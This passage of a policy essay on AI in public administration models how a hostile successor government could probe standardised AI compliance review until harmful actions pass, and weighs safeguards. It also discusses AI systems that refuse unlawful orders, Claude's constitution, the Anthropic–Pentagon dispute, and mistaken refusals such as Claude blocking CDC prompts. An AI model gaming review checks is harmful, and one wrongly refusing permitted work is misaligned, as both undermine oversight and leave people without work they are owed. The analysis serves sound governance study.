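|---|---|
| p | Chance that a hostile successor finds at least one damaging action that passes review and lasts long enough to matter |
| x | Scale: the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, from 0 to 1 |
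| s | Codification: how standardised and repeatable the tests are, from 0 to 1 |
| μ0 | Vulnerability that exists even without the standardised system |
| η | How much vulnerability each unit of scale and codification adds |
| r | Safeguards, which reduce μ0 and η |

The formula comes from counting attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Automating more decisions gives the successor more places to try, and standard tests make a trick that worked in one place more likely to work in another. Peterson treats the number of successes as random with an average of μ0 + ηxs. The chance of no success is then exp(−(μ0 + ηxs)), so p = 1 − exp(−(μ0 + ηxs)).

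Peterson gives no values for μ0, η or s, so the numbers here are as invented as the benefits agency. With μ0 = 0.05, η = 0.5 and s = 0.8, a hostile successor has about a 16% chance of success when 30% of decisions go through the system (x = 0.3). At x = 0.8 the chance is 31%. It passes 20% at x = 0.43, which follows from solving the formula for x:

x = (−ln(1 − 0.20) − μ0) ÷ (ηs) = (0.223 − 0.05) ÷ 0.4 ≈ 0.43

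These figures apply when a hostile government is already in office. If voters had a 10% chance of electing one, the overall risk at x = 0.8 would be about 3%.

### Why clearer tests help and then stop helping

A hostile government can also break the rules openly, and clearer tests make this harder. When 167 caseworkers each apply their own idea of a suspicious claim, nobody can easily prove that one office is persecuting a town. Written criteria and logs make it hard to hide that a fraud score uses postcodes. But the most obvious abuses disappear first, so each further round of standardisation prevents fewer abuses while still making the tests easier to learn.

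Peterson combines the two routes. If F0 is the chance that open abuse succeeds, the chance that at least one route succeeds is F = 1 − (1 − F0) × (1 − p). To put numbers on this, suppose that open abuse has a 50% chance of success without any codification and that the chance falls as F0 = 0.5 × exp(−3s). With x = 0.8 and the other values as before:

| Codification (s) | Open abuse succeeds | An abuse that passes review succeeds | At least one succeeds |
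|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 22% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 31% | 34% |
| 1 | 2% | 36% | 38% |

Risk falls until s reaches about 0.48 and then rises again. The country is still safer with complete codification than with none. If only 30% of decisions went through the system, risk would not start rising until s reached about 0.78, because the successor would have fewer places to use what it had learned.

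### Making the tests harder to learn

Peterson describes three safeguards that each reduce a different part of the risk. One is to limit repeated attempts. If the minister's office could submit five rule changes a year instead of 50, and each had a 1% chance of success, its chance of getting a damaging one through would fall from 39% to 5%. The agency would also have to limit who can run trial versions, or the staff could make their 50 attempts in private.

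Another option is to have an outside body test each proposed rule on its own copy of the system, so that the people who control the live system couldn't keep adjusting a proposal until it passed. This makes it harder for honest officials to find out why a correction to the payslip rule failed. The outside body could explain its reasons in writing but limit the number of trials.

The last safeguard is a fast remedy. If a court or inspector reverses a harmful rule within two weeks, the minister gains little from having found it. Robodebt's income averaging continued for more than a year after the first tribunal rulings against it, which would have given a successor plenty of time to use it.

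If the safeguards together halved η to 0.25, the chance of success at x = 0.8 would fall from 31% to 19%. They can't reduce η to zero, because courts need time to hear evidence and officials need tests that predict fairly well what a court would accept. Peterson also expects safeguards to lag behind automation, because savings arrive quickly while an independent inspectorate needs a statute, a budget and staff. Later governments may undo only part of what they inherit, since rebuilding a large system is expensive.

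### Auditability and standardisation

Peterson proposes escaping this trade-off by separating two aspects of codification that governments usually adopt together. Auditability is how well overseers can trace and challenge what happened, and standardisation is how stable and reusable the pass mark is for insiders. In the model, more auditability always lowers the risk, while more standardisation always raises it.

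An agency could adjust auditability and standardisation separately. Suppose a compliance system scores each proposed action from 0 to 1, blocks anything below 0.3, passes anything above 0.7 and sends the rest to a person. Keeping fuller logs increases auditability. Narrowing the middle band to between 0.45 and 0.55 increases standardisation, because insiders can then predict almost every result. Peterson's model therefore supports keeping detailed logs and a wide middle band.

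A wider band needs more reviewers. If twenty reviewers can together read 600 claims a day properly, and the agency receives 4,000, the band can contain 15% of them. If the caseload doubled and the agency hired nobody, that share would fall to 7.5%. Pressure to save money therefore pushes agencies towards standardisation, even if nobody has decided that it is a good idea.

The separation is also less clear in practice than in the model. A log of why the system flagged each proposal would help an inspector, but it would help the minister's staff just as much. Auditability lowers risk in the model partly because Peterson assumes it affects only open abuse. To get this benefit, an agency would have to give inspectors the full log and restrict what the minister's office could see.

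### How far to trust the model

Nobody has estimated Peterson's model on data. Peterson assumes that standard tests make each attempt more likely to succeed, so the finding that codification helps a hostile insider is close to an assumption of the model. Peterson shows that the results keep the same direction under several changes to the formula, but their size changes. If a successor needed two successful moves instead of one to do lasting damage, the 31% chance at x = 0.8 would fall to about 5%.

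Clearer tests may also leave less to exploit. A statute that listed the only permitted grounds for holding a claim would make the test easier to learn, but the minister might find that nothing useful to them would pass it. Peterson accepts this and multiplies s, the degree of codification, by the share of contested cases that remain exploitable. If codification rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while that share falls from 80% to 40%, the product falls from 0.40 to 0.32, and so does the risk it represents. Peterson doubts that rules can remove ambiguity this quickly in constitutional disputes, but it seems quite possible in benefits law, which relies on income limits and dates.

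Other simplifications understate the danger. The basic formula treats decision points as independent, but agencies often share software, so one trick might work in many of them at once. It also treats open and disguised abuse as separate, but a successor could use disguised abuse to weaken the courts and then break the rules openly.

Peterson's predictions could be tested. After a change of government, agencies with more standardised systems should take more actions that pass review but still provoke public dispute. The effect should be strongest where insiders can try again quickly and weakest where AI only advises. Internal records should show proposals that officials reworded and resubmitted until they passed.

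Until someone has checked whether the model holds in practice, it is a good reason to control who can experiment with a compliance system, but it does little to justify keeping the system's records from inspectors. New York reviewed 32 published audits and missed at least 16 of the problems in them, so it is far from the point where better records would help a hostile successor more than the public.

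## How people challenge an automated decision

Appeals can reveal faults that auditors overlook. An audit of 400 claims will often miss a fault that affects only foster carers, but every carer whom the software wrongly refuses gets a letter and can check it against what she earns. Finding faults this way requires contestability, meaning that affected people can in practice learn of a decision, challenge it and get it corrected.

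When a benefits agency uses software to refuse a claim, the claimant has to know that software was involved and needs reasons specific enough to answer. She also needs to see the data behind those reasons and to reach a reviewer who is free to decide afresh. Someone has to suspend the decision's harmful effects while she challenges it, and afterwards the agency should correct similar cases. Failure at one step can make the others useless. For example, a fair tribunal can't help a claimant who never saw the notice, and a family may lose its home before it wins its appeal.

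### A hearing before the money stops

American law on challenging automated decisions began with decisions that officials made using paper files. New York officials stopped a woman's welfare payments after her landlady told them, wrongly, that her husband visited every night. She waited four months for a hearing. By then she and her four small children had lost their apartment over unpaid rent, and the children had become ill for lack of food, according to *The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits*, a 1969 law review comment. She joined a lawsuit that reached the US Supreme Court as *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

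The Court ruled that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments. New York already held hearings afterwards and repaid people who won, but the justices reasoned that stopping the payments first could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". A person in that position also has little time to fight an agency.

The hearing can be informal. The recipient must receive detailed reasons in good time and be able to question adverse witnesses, present her case orally and bring a lawyer if she has one. The decision-maker must be impartial, have taken no part in the original decision, and give reasons based on the evidence and rules presented at the hearing. New York let recipients write to a senior official, but the Court noted that many could not write effectively, and that in a letter they could not respond to what the official seemed to consider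 important. Michigan's multiple-choice fraud questionnaire had the same defect in a worse form.

Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were cheating, and that many of them could never repay the money. The majority conceded that the state would probably not recover it, but thought prompt hearings could limit the cost.

### Three factors and an automated cut

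Six years later the Court declined to extend this rule to disability benefits. A state agency had sent George Eldridge a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it had tentatively concluded that he was no longer disabled. It invited him to send more evidence before making a final decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Court held that these steps were enough, because he could have a full hearing later and would receive back payments if he won.

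The U.S. Supreme Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure together with the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

Suppose the benefits agency's software recommends stopping 10,000 income supplements of $100 a week, 1,000 of these cuts are wrong, and hearings take four weeks to arrange. If everyone asks for a hearing and keeps receiving the money until then, the agency pays $3.6 million to 9,000 people who are not entitled to it, so that the other 1,000 receive $400,000 on time. Counting only money, the case for stopping payments before the hearings is strong. But the supplement goes to people with low incomes, like the welfare payments in *Goldberg*, whereas Eldridge's benefit did not depend on financial need. A family can lose its home after a month without the supplement,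 and back payments don't restore it.

Automation affects the second factor most. The Court trusted Eldridge's procedure partly because it relied on doctors' reports, his representative could see the file, and the agency disclosed its tentative conclusion. A program that stops payments overnight has none of these protections. Its mistakes also tend to share a cause, so a single safeguard can prevent many of them. If staff checked a random sample of 200 proposed cuts, they would find about 20 errors. If most of these involved one kind of payslip, they could correct hundreds of other cases without a hearing. A judge who considered only what a hearing would add to one claimant's case would underestimate the value of testing the software first.

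### A rule that nobody announced

Under American administrative law, an agency that decides someone's case must give that person notice and a chance to respond, and an agency that makes a general rule must usually let the public comment. Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* that automated systems do both at once and undermine both protections. For example, the code that interprets four-weekly payslips is a general rule, but the public never had a chance to comment on it. A claimant sees only its result in her own case, and the official hearing her appeal may have no power to change the code.

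Claimants can sue an agency that denies them due process or fails in its duty to consult the public. CDT's *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), a campaign group's guide to lawsuits over disability benefits, covers both grounds.

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), argue that people need an individual right to contest AI decisions as well as rules that govern whole systems. They distinguish versions of this right by whether the law specifies the procedure precisely or sets a broad standard such as fairness, and by whether it grants only a procedure or adds substantive rights that a reviewer must enforce. The second distinction matters more for a policy like Robodebt. If an appeal considered only whether the software had followed its instructions, a claimant could have a prompt, courteous hearing and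 still lose because the program had averaged her income correctly.

### Learning that software decided

Someone who receives a standard refusal letter may not suspect that an algorithm decided her case, so she may not ask for the human review that European law entitles her to after a fully automated decision. Nearly two in five respondents to a Dutch survey did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026).

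Computable reported that Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the Dutch data protection authority, wants government bodies to disclose every use of an algorithm in a decision, for example in the letter that accompanies it. Wolfsen said much suffering would have been prevented if the tax authority and the student finance agency had been more open about their fraud algorithms and judges had been more alert.

Notice requirements can still be vulnerable to political pressure. Colorado passed the first American state law guaranteeing notice, explanation and human review of automated decisions in certain sectors. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, blames federal pressure for Colorado's decision to cut the law back. The Justice Department had joined one of Elon Musk's companies in a lawsuit against the law, and the state acted within weeks, before any court had ruled.

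### Reasons that a person can answer

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her automatically. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not told her enough about how it had assessed her, and the court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the CJEU what the agency had to disclose.

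The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, according to Covington's *CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision making and trade secrets* (2025). If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot contain a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

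Explanations of what would have changed the result can expose an unlawful rule. After a lender automatically refused a Finnish man a loan, he discovered that he would have received it if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. But these explanations can miss an error in the data. Suppose the income limit for the supplement is $400 a week. The warehouse worker earns $1,200 every four weeks, or $300 a week, but the software treats her pay as fortnightly and calculates $600 a week. A letter telling her that she would have qualified with an income below $400 is accurate but useless, because her income is already below $400. She can find the mistake only if the letter also gives the $600 figure and the payslip it came from.

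In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions, and it took comments until May 26. It planned to publish a final version later that year, according to CPDP's workshop notice *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. The draft distinguishes a general explanation, usually available before any decision, from a personal one, which people can request and which covers the data used, the weight of each factor and any intermediate scores (Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026)).

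The Dutch data protection authority believes no current technique gives a sufficient explanation for the most opaque models. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that the regulator also rejects asking a language model to explain itself, because the model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. Before using a model, an organisation would have to establish that it could explain the results. If applied strictly, this requirement would keep many current AI models out of fully automated decisions with serious effects, though organisations could still use them to advise a person who makes the decision.

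Even a good explanation can arrive too late for an appeal. Organisations normally have a month to answer a request, and up to three months in complex cases, while claimants in Michigan had 30 days to appeal. If both time limits applied to an agency, it could explain a refusal after the time to appeal had passed. The appeal period should start when the claimant receives the explanation.

### The file and the second decision-maker

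Claimants also need the records themselves, since a summary may repeat the error they want to correct. European data protection law lets people request their data, but a ruling in March 2026 allows organisations to refuse abusive requests, even a person's first. The man in that case had asked a company for his data 13 days after subscribing to its newsletter, according to Reed Smith's *Access denied* (2026). The Court of Justice of the EU (2026) explained that anyone claiming compensation must also show actual damage. A claimant who wants the wage record behind a refused benefit has a clearly legitimate reason to ask, so the ruling should not affect her much. But an agency that receives thousands of similar requests may be tempted to call them abusive.

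The reviewer must then be free to disagree. *Goldberg* bars the official who made the original decision from reviewing it, but when software made the decision, replacing the official is not enough, because a new caseworker who enters the same payslip into the same program will get the same answer. The reviewer has to be able to calculate the income herself, decide whether the rule is lawful, and reverse the result without the software's approval.

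American health insurance offers some evidence that outside review makes insurers more careful. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare for older and disabled Americans, an independent body automatically reviews any denial that the insurer upholds on appeal. In 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people with low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. Neither of the other two markets has automatic outside medical review (KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026)). Federal inspectors have suggested that outside review may partly explain the gap, although the three markets also cover different patients and treatments.

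### Stopping the harm in the meantime

Courts can suspend a decision while they consider it. The first judge in Eldridge's case restored his disability benefits until the court ruled. Juan DeJesus, one of the *Goldberg* plaintiffs, lost his payments for refusing drug counselling that he said he didn't need. He got them back the day after he filed his complaint. But few claimants have a lawyer ready to go to court, and software may carry out a decision before a judge can act.

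A legislature could require that an appeal automatically suspend the decision being challenged. The agency would have to keep paying benefits, and could not collect a disputed debt, until an independent reviewer decided. This would also remove the agency's incentive to delay appeals. Repaying people later is a poor substitute for suspension because some harms are irreversible. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Humans in the Loop*, count ruined credit, worsened health and preventable deaths among the consequences of algorithmic systems in public benefits.

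Suspension helps the warehouse worker less, because she is applying for the first time and has no payment to keep. She needs a fast decision or a provisional payment while her appeal is pending. Patients waiting for an insurer to approve a treatment are in the same position.

### How many people appeal and win

Medicare Advantage has unusually good data on appeals against denials of prior authorisation, which is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. Insurers made 52.8 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed (KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026)). That is about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so insurers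 reversed roughly 9% of all denials. The figures don't separate decisions made with AI from the rest.

The 67% reversal rate for 2025 covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, which KFF weighted by enrolment, so it doesn't necessarily mean that appeals became less successful. No comparable appeal rate is available because insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals.

In the 2024 figures, insurers reversed about four in five of the denials that people appealed, but the rate for all denials could be very different. People who appeal may have stronger cases or more helpful doctors than those who don't, and nobody knows what would have happened to the other 88.5% of denials. If every denial had been appealed, insurers could have reversed anywhere from about 9% to 98% of them. A reversal also doesn't always prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available,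 since a doctor may have left out a document and supplied it later.

The Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Mathews*. Eldridge's supporters noted that officials had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that people appealed after reconsideration, but the overall reversal rate was only 3.3%. The Court gave these figures limited weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence throughout, and 30% to 40% of appealed cases included fresh medical examinations.

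### 400 corrections out of 10,000 errors

Suppose half of the benefits agency's 20,000 wrong decisions a year are wrongful denials. If 5% of those 10,000 people appeal and 80% of their appeals succeed, the agency corrects

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 400

wrongful denials, or 4%. The other 9,600 people still go without money they are owed, including 100 who appealed and lost.

The agency refuses about 200,000 claims a year, and 95% of those refusals, or 190,000, are correct. If one in a thousand of the people correctly refused also appeals and loses, the agency receives 690 appeals in total and grants about 400 of them, or 58%. A newspaper could accurately report that most appeals succeed, and the agency could accurately reply that 95% of its refusals are correct. Neither figure shows that about 9,600 of the 10,000 wrongful denials, or 96%, remain uncorrected.

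For the same reason, improving the tribunal achieves less than helping people reach it. The last row of the table assumes that 6,000 of the wrongful denials come from shared faults, that successful appeals expose all these faults, and that the agency then reopens every affected claim.

| Change | Wrongful denials corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| Reviewers decide every appeal correctly | 500 |
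| Twice as many people appeal | 800 |
| The agency reopens claims with the same fault | 6,160 |

### Helping people who never appeal

Automatic reopening works best because it doesn't depend on 6,000 people each reading a letter, finding a payslip and writing back. But the agency will search for similar cases only if it treats a successful appeal as evidence of a general fault. Robodebt's administrators corrected individual debts after tribunal rulings but kept using income averaging. A law could require the agency to investigate whether the error behind each successful appeal might affect others, and let the tribunal order a search for similar cases.

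Collective action can force an agency to address a general fault. An agency can try to end a single lawsuit by giving the claimant what she wants, as the Australian department did when it recalculated a woman's debt as zero. In *Goldberg*, most of the 20 named plaintiffs got a hearing or their payments back during the litigation, but the case continued and changed the rule for everyone. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld an order that protected a whole class of disabled adults in Idaho from cuts to their care budgets, because the state's notices did not adequately explain the cuts.

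Such cases take years. The French complaint on behalf of Uber drivers dates from 2020. CNIL reports that Dutch regulators fined Uber €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024 over other parts of the complaint, but didn't rule on the automated suspensions until 2026. Fines may deter a company, but they don't repay drivers' lost income.

An ombudsman can investigate without waiting for a lawsuit, and can compare many complaints that a tribunal would hear one at a time. In 2017, the Dutch ombudsman found that parents claiming childcare benefits had been treated unfairly. But ombudsmen can usually only make recommendations, which an agency can reject. The Australian ombudsman's experience with Robodebt also shows how much they depend on honest answers from the agencies they investigate.

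Placing the burden of proof on the agency helps people earlier. If the agency had to prove a debt from actual payslips, an unanswered letter would leave the debt unproved, whereas in Michigan an unanswered questionnaire led to a finding of fraud. The rule works less well for new claims, because only the claimant may know about cash earnings or a change at home. A sensible approach would require the agency to prove its case whenever it stops a payment or demands money back. New claimants would have to supply facts that only they know, but would not have to prove that the agency's databases are wrong before anyone checks them.

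### Appeals written by software

AI tools could help people who find forms difficult or can't afford a lawyer. A tool could compare the $600 in the refusal with the worker's payslip, find the missing fortnight and draft an appeal in minutes. There is little evidence yet on whether these tools help people win, but German social courts attribute much of their growing caseload to AI-generated claims.

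Suppose half of the agency's 10,000 wrongly refused claimants and 10% of its 190,000 correctly refused claimants use a tool to appeal. The agency then receives 24,000 appeals instead of 690. If 80% of the justified appeals still succeed, it corrects 4,000 wrongful denials, ten times as many as before. But the success rate falls from 58% to 17%, so managers could wrongly conclude that the additional appeals are worthless. At two hours each, the appeals would occupy 32 officials who each have 1,500 hours a year for the work, compared with one official for the original 690.

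An agency that can't hire 31 more officials will be tempted to let software decide the appeals as well. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, describes understaffed American state agencies already experimenting with AI for benefits. One agency claimed its system had "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules. If the same software decided both the claim and the appeal, it could misread the payslip twice, and the claimant would have two consistent refusals to overcome.

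The agency could instead let software grant appeals when a payslip clearly proves the claimant right, and have a person decide any appeal the software would reject. Most of the 20,000 unsuccessful appeals would still need an official's time, so this would save less time than managers might hope. Software could save more time by grouping appeals that make the same argument. Officials could then settle a disputed rule once and apply the answer to the whole group, while still reading each file for facts that set it apart.

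## Whether AI systems can replace the official who says no

An official who refuses an unlawful order can prevent a wrong decision that an appeal could only correct afterward. An IRS commissioner did this when he put Nixon's list of enemies in a safe. An agency that has replaced its caseworkers with software has few people left who could refuse, so some lawyers and AI companies want the software itself to do it.

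*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why losing these people could matter even if nobody is planning a coup. A government that ignores its voters still needs people to staff its army and police, and they can refuse to act against the public. If governments automate their security forces for ordinary reasons, such as cost or competition with rivals, they will need the public's cooperation less and have less reason to serve it. Software that refuses unlawful orders would restore only part of this check, because somebody has to train it to refuse, while a soldier may refuse to shoot for personal reasons, such as the chance that his sister is in the crowd.

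### Software that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when their user orders them to. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever it served their user. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), O'Keefe warns that without specific legal requirements, government AI systems could be "unwaveringly obedient". One such system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

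At the invented benefits agency, the difference would depend on the order.

| Instruction | Obedient system | Law-following system |
|---|---|---|
| Hold up claims from an opposition town | Holds them up | Refuses |
| Raise debts from averaged annual income | Raises them | Depends on whose reading of the law it uses |
| Penalise all 30,000 people who broke a rule, mostly by filing a form late | Penalises them | Penalises them |

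The second instruction was Robodebt's. If the agency's leadership had told the software how to read the law, the software would have gone ahead, because the cabinet proposal said no new law was needed. If the developer had told it, a private company would have been interpreting a statute for the government. The software could instead predict what a court would decide, but its prediction would not have the legal force of a ruling, and judges disagree. A sensible compromise would be for the software to treat court rulings as binding, refuse clearly unlawful instructions, and send doubtful cases to a named official who must give written reasons for going ahead.

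That official may still rely on a biased legal opinion. Lawfare asks whether the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on the law, needs reform so that its opinions can't be used as cover for harmful uses of AI. It also asks whether government systems could comply with court orders automatically.

The third instruction is lawful, so a law-following system would carry it out. O'Keefe accepts that the law will always have gaps, that clever AI systems will be good at finding them, and that exploiting a loophole is legal by definition. One of O'Keefe's examples is a system that combines purchased data, security camera footage and mortgage applications to find unsolved crimes. The government may have collected all of this lawfully, but it could search its opponents' records and ignore its allies'. O'Keefe thinks law-following systems also need good "character", which a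 statute can't define in general but legislators could assess in a particular system, much as they question a nominee for office. This is partly why O'Keefe wants Congress to approve individual systems.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) observe that people who seize power illegitimately have historically needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens. The writers want Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help such people, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, quotes this passage and points out that people usually reserve this kind of conscientious objection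 for those with real moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors.

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to judge legitimacy by considering whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. This goes further than checking whether they follow the law, because a government can act legally and still fail all three tests.

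OpenAI has been more reluctant to let its models make such judgments. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want models to pursue this goal on their own. Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how they should behave, and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

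OpenAI accepts that some people will disagree with the result in particular cases. When it is unclear how the Model Spec applies, the model should use the preamble to help it decide. OpenAI's approach starts from a chain of instructions, while Anthropic explicitly gives its model the role of the reluctant official.

These documents give the public only weak assurance. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's constitution as a tool for training a model, with no binding force on the company. An essay in Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule. Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution* also applies only to general-access models and acknowledges that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A government that buys a specialised model therefore can't assume that it will refuse the orders a general-access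 model would refuse. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better* points out that it is also unclear what Claude should do if the people entitled to instruct it are themselves acting illegitimately.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Defense Department, and its software played no part in the refusal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used its models, and could not alter them or shut them down.

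In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If the company refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court noted that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, while the first implied it was a danger.

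Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 3, under a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The next day his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

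The designation rested on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked both orders and the designation under one of the statutes. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to the law firm Jones Walker. On August 27 Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, punished it without first giving it a chance to respond, and misapplied the statute.

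The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the second statute. It upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, but Lin's ruling remained in effect (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

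### Who should set the limits

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the country fights. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says it can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The limits also raise a practical worry. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the department call it in real time if it needed an exception to one of them, but an officer with 30 seconds to stop a missile can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone.

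Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and was refusing only uses that its technology could not safely support or that would undermine democratic values. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the D.C. Circuit's decision leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

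Thayer is right that nobody elected Amodei. But a limit that both sides know before they sign is much weaker than a veto, because the department is free to buy from someone else, as Lin stressed. Approval by phone would have been closer to a veto, though only over uses that the contract otherwise prohibited. On surveillance, the government's promise to stay within the law does not address Amodei's complaint that the law has not caught up. Congress could close that gap with more authority than a supplier or a defence secretary.

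The courts have not settled who should set the limits. Lin ruled on how the government may punish a company that disagrees with it, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on whether a statute allowed the department to exclude a company.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still affect any supplier whose software refuses orders. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. According to ABC News, the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. A future government could use the same argument against a model trained to refuse unlawful orders. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement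 of restrictions".

### One model in place of 167 caseworkers

Officials also differ from one another more than copies of one AI model do. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that civil servants' varied moral outlooks correct and complement each other. Some question an instruction that others would accept, and a few report it to outsiders. Schmitz and Bryson argue that better information processing can't replace this variety and may threaten it, leaving a bureaucracy less able to resist even extreme policies that a government is entitled to pursue.

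Suppose a minister gives the benefits agency an unlawful order, and each of its 167 caseworkers independently has a 2% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.98¹⁶⁷, or about 97%. If the agency instead uses a model that recognises 60% of unlawful orders, the chance of an objection is 60%, however many copies it runs. But the model's refusal would stop the order for every claim, while a lone caseworker would stop it only for her own files unless she persuaded others or called a journalist.

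One reply is to use several independent models and stop whenever any of them objects. If three models each miss 40% of unlawful orders and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss only 0.4³, or 6.4%. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so their mistakes will often coincide. Suppose 20% of unlawful orders look lawful to all three models, and each independently misses a quarter of the rest. Each model still misses 40% overall, but all three now miss

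0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.21

or 21% of the orders. This is still much better than one model, though officials who can test their wording in private will do better than these figures suggest.

Using more models also produces more mistaken refusals. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. If each of the three models wrongly objected to 1% of lawful instructions, together they would stop about 3%, or about 120 of the benefits agency's 4,000 claims a day. If the models checked only changes to rules, thresholds and software, and the agency made 500 of those a year, staff would have to review about 15 false alarms a year. The agency should therefore use the models to check what managers tell the software to do, and keep enough caseworkers to notice what the models miss.

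### Reports to the legislature

A refusal may achieve little if nobody outside the agency learns of it, because the minister can find another way to do what was refused. Lawfare asks whether government AI could automatically report abuses to Congress, send committees updates in real time, or comply with subpoenas by itself.

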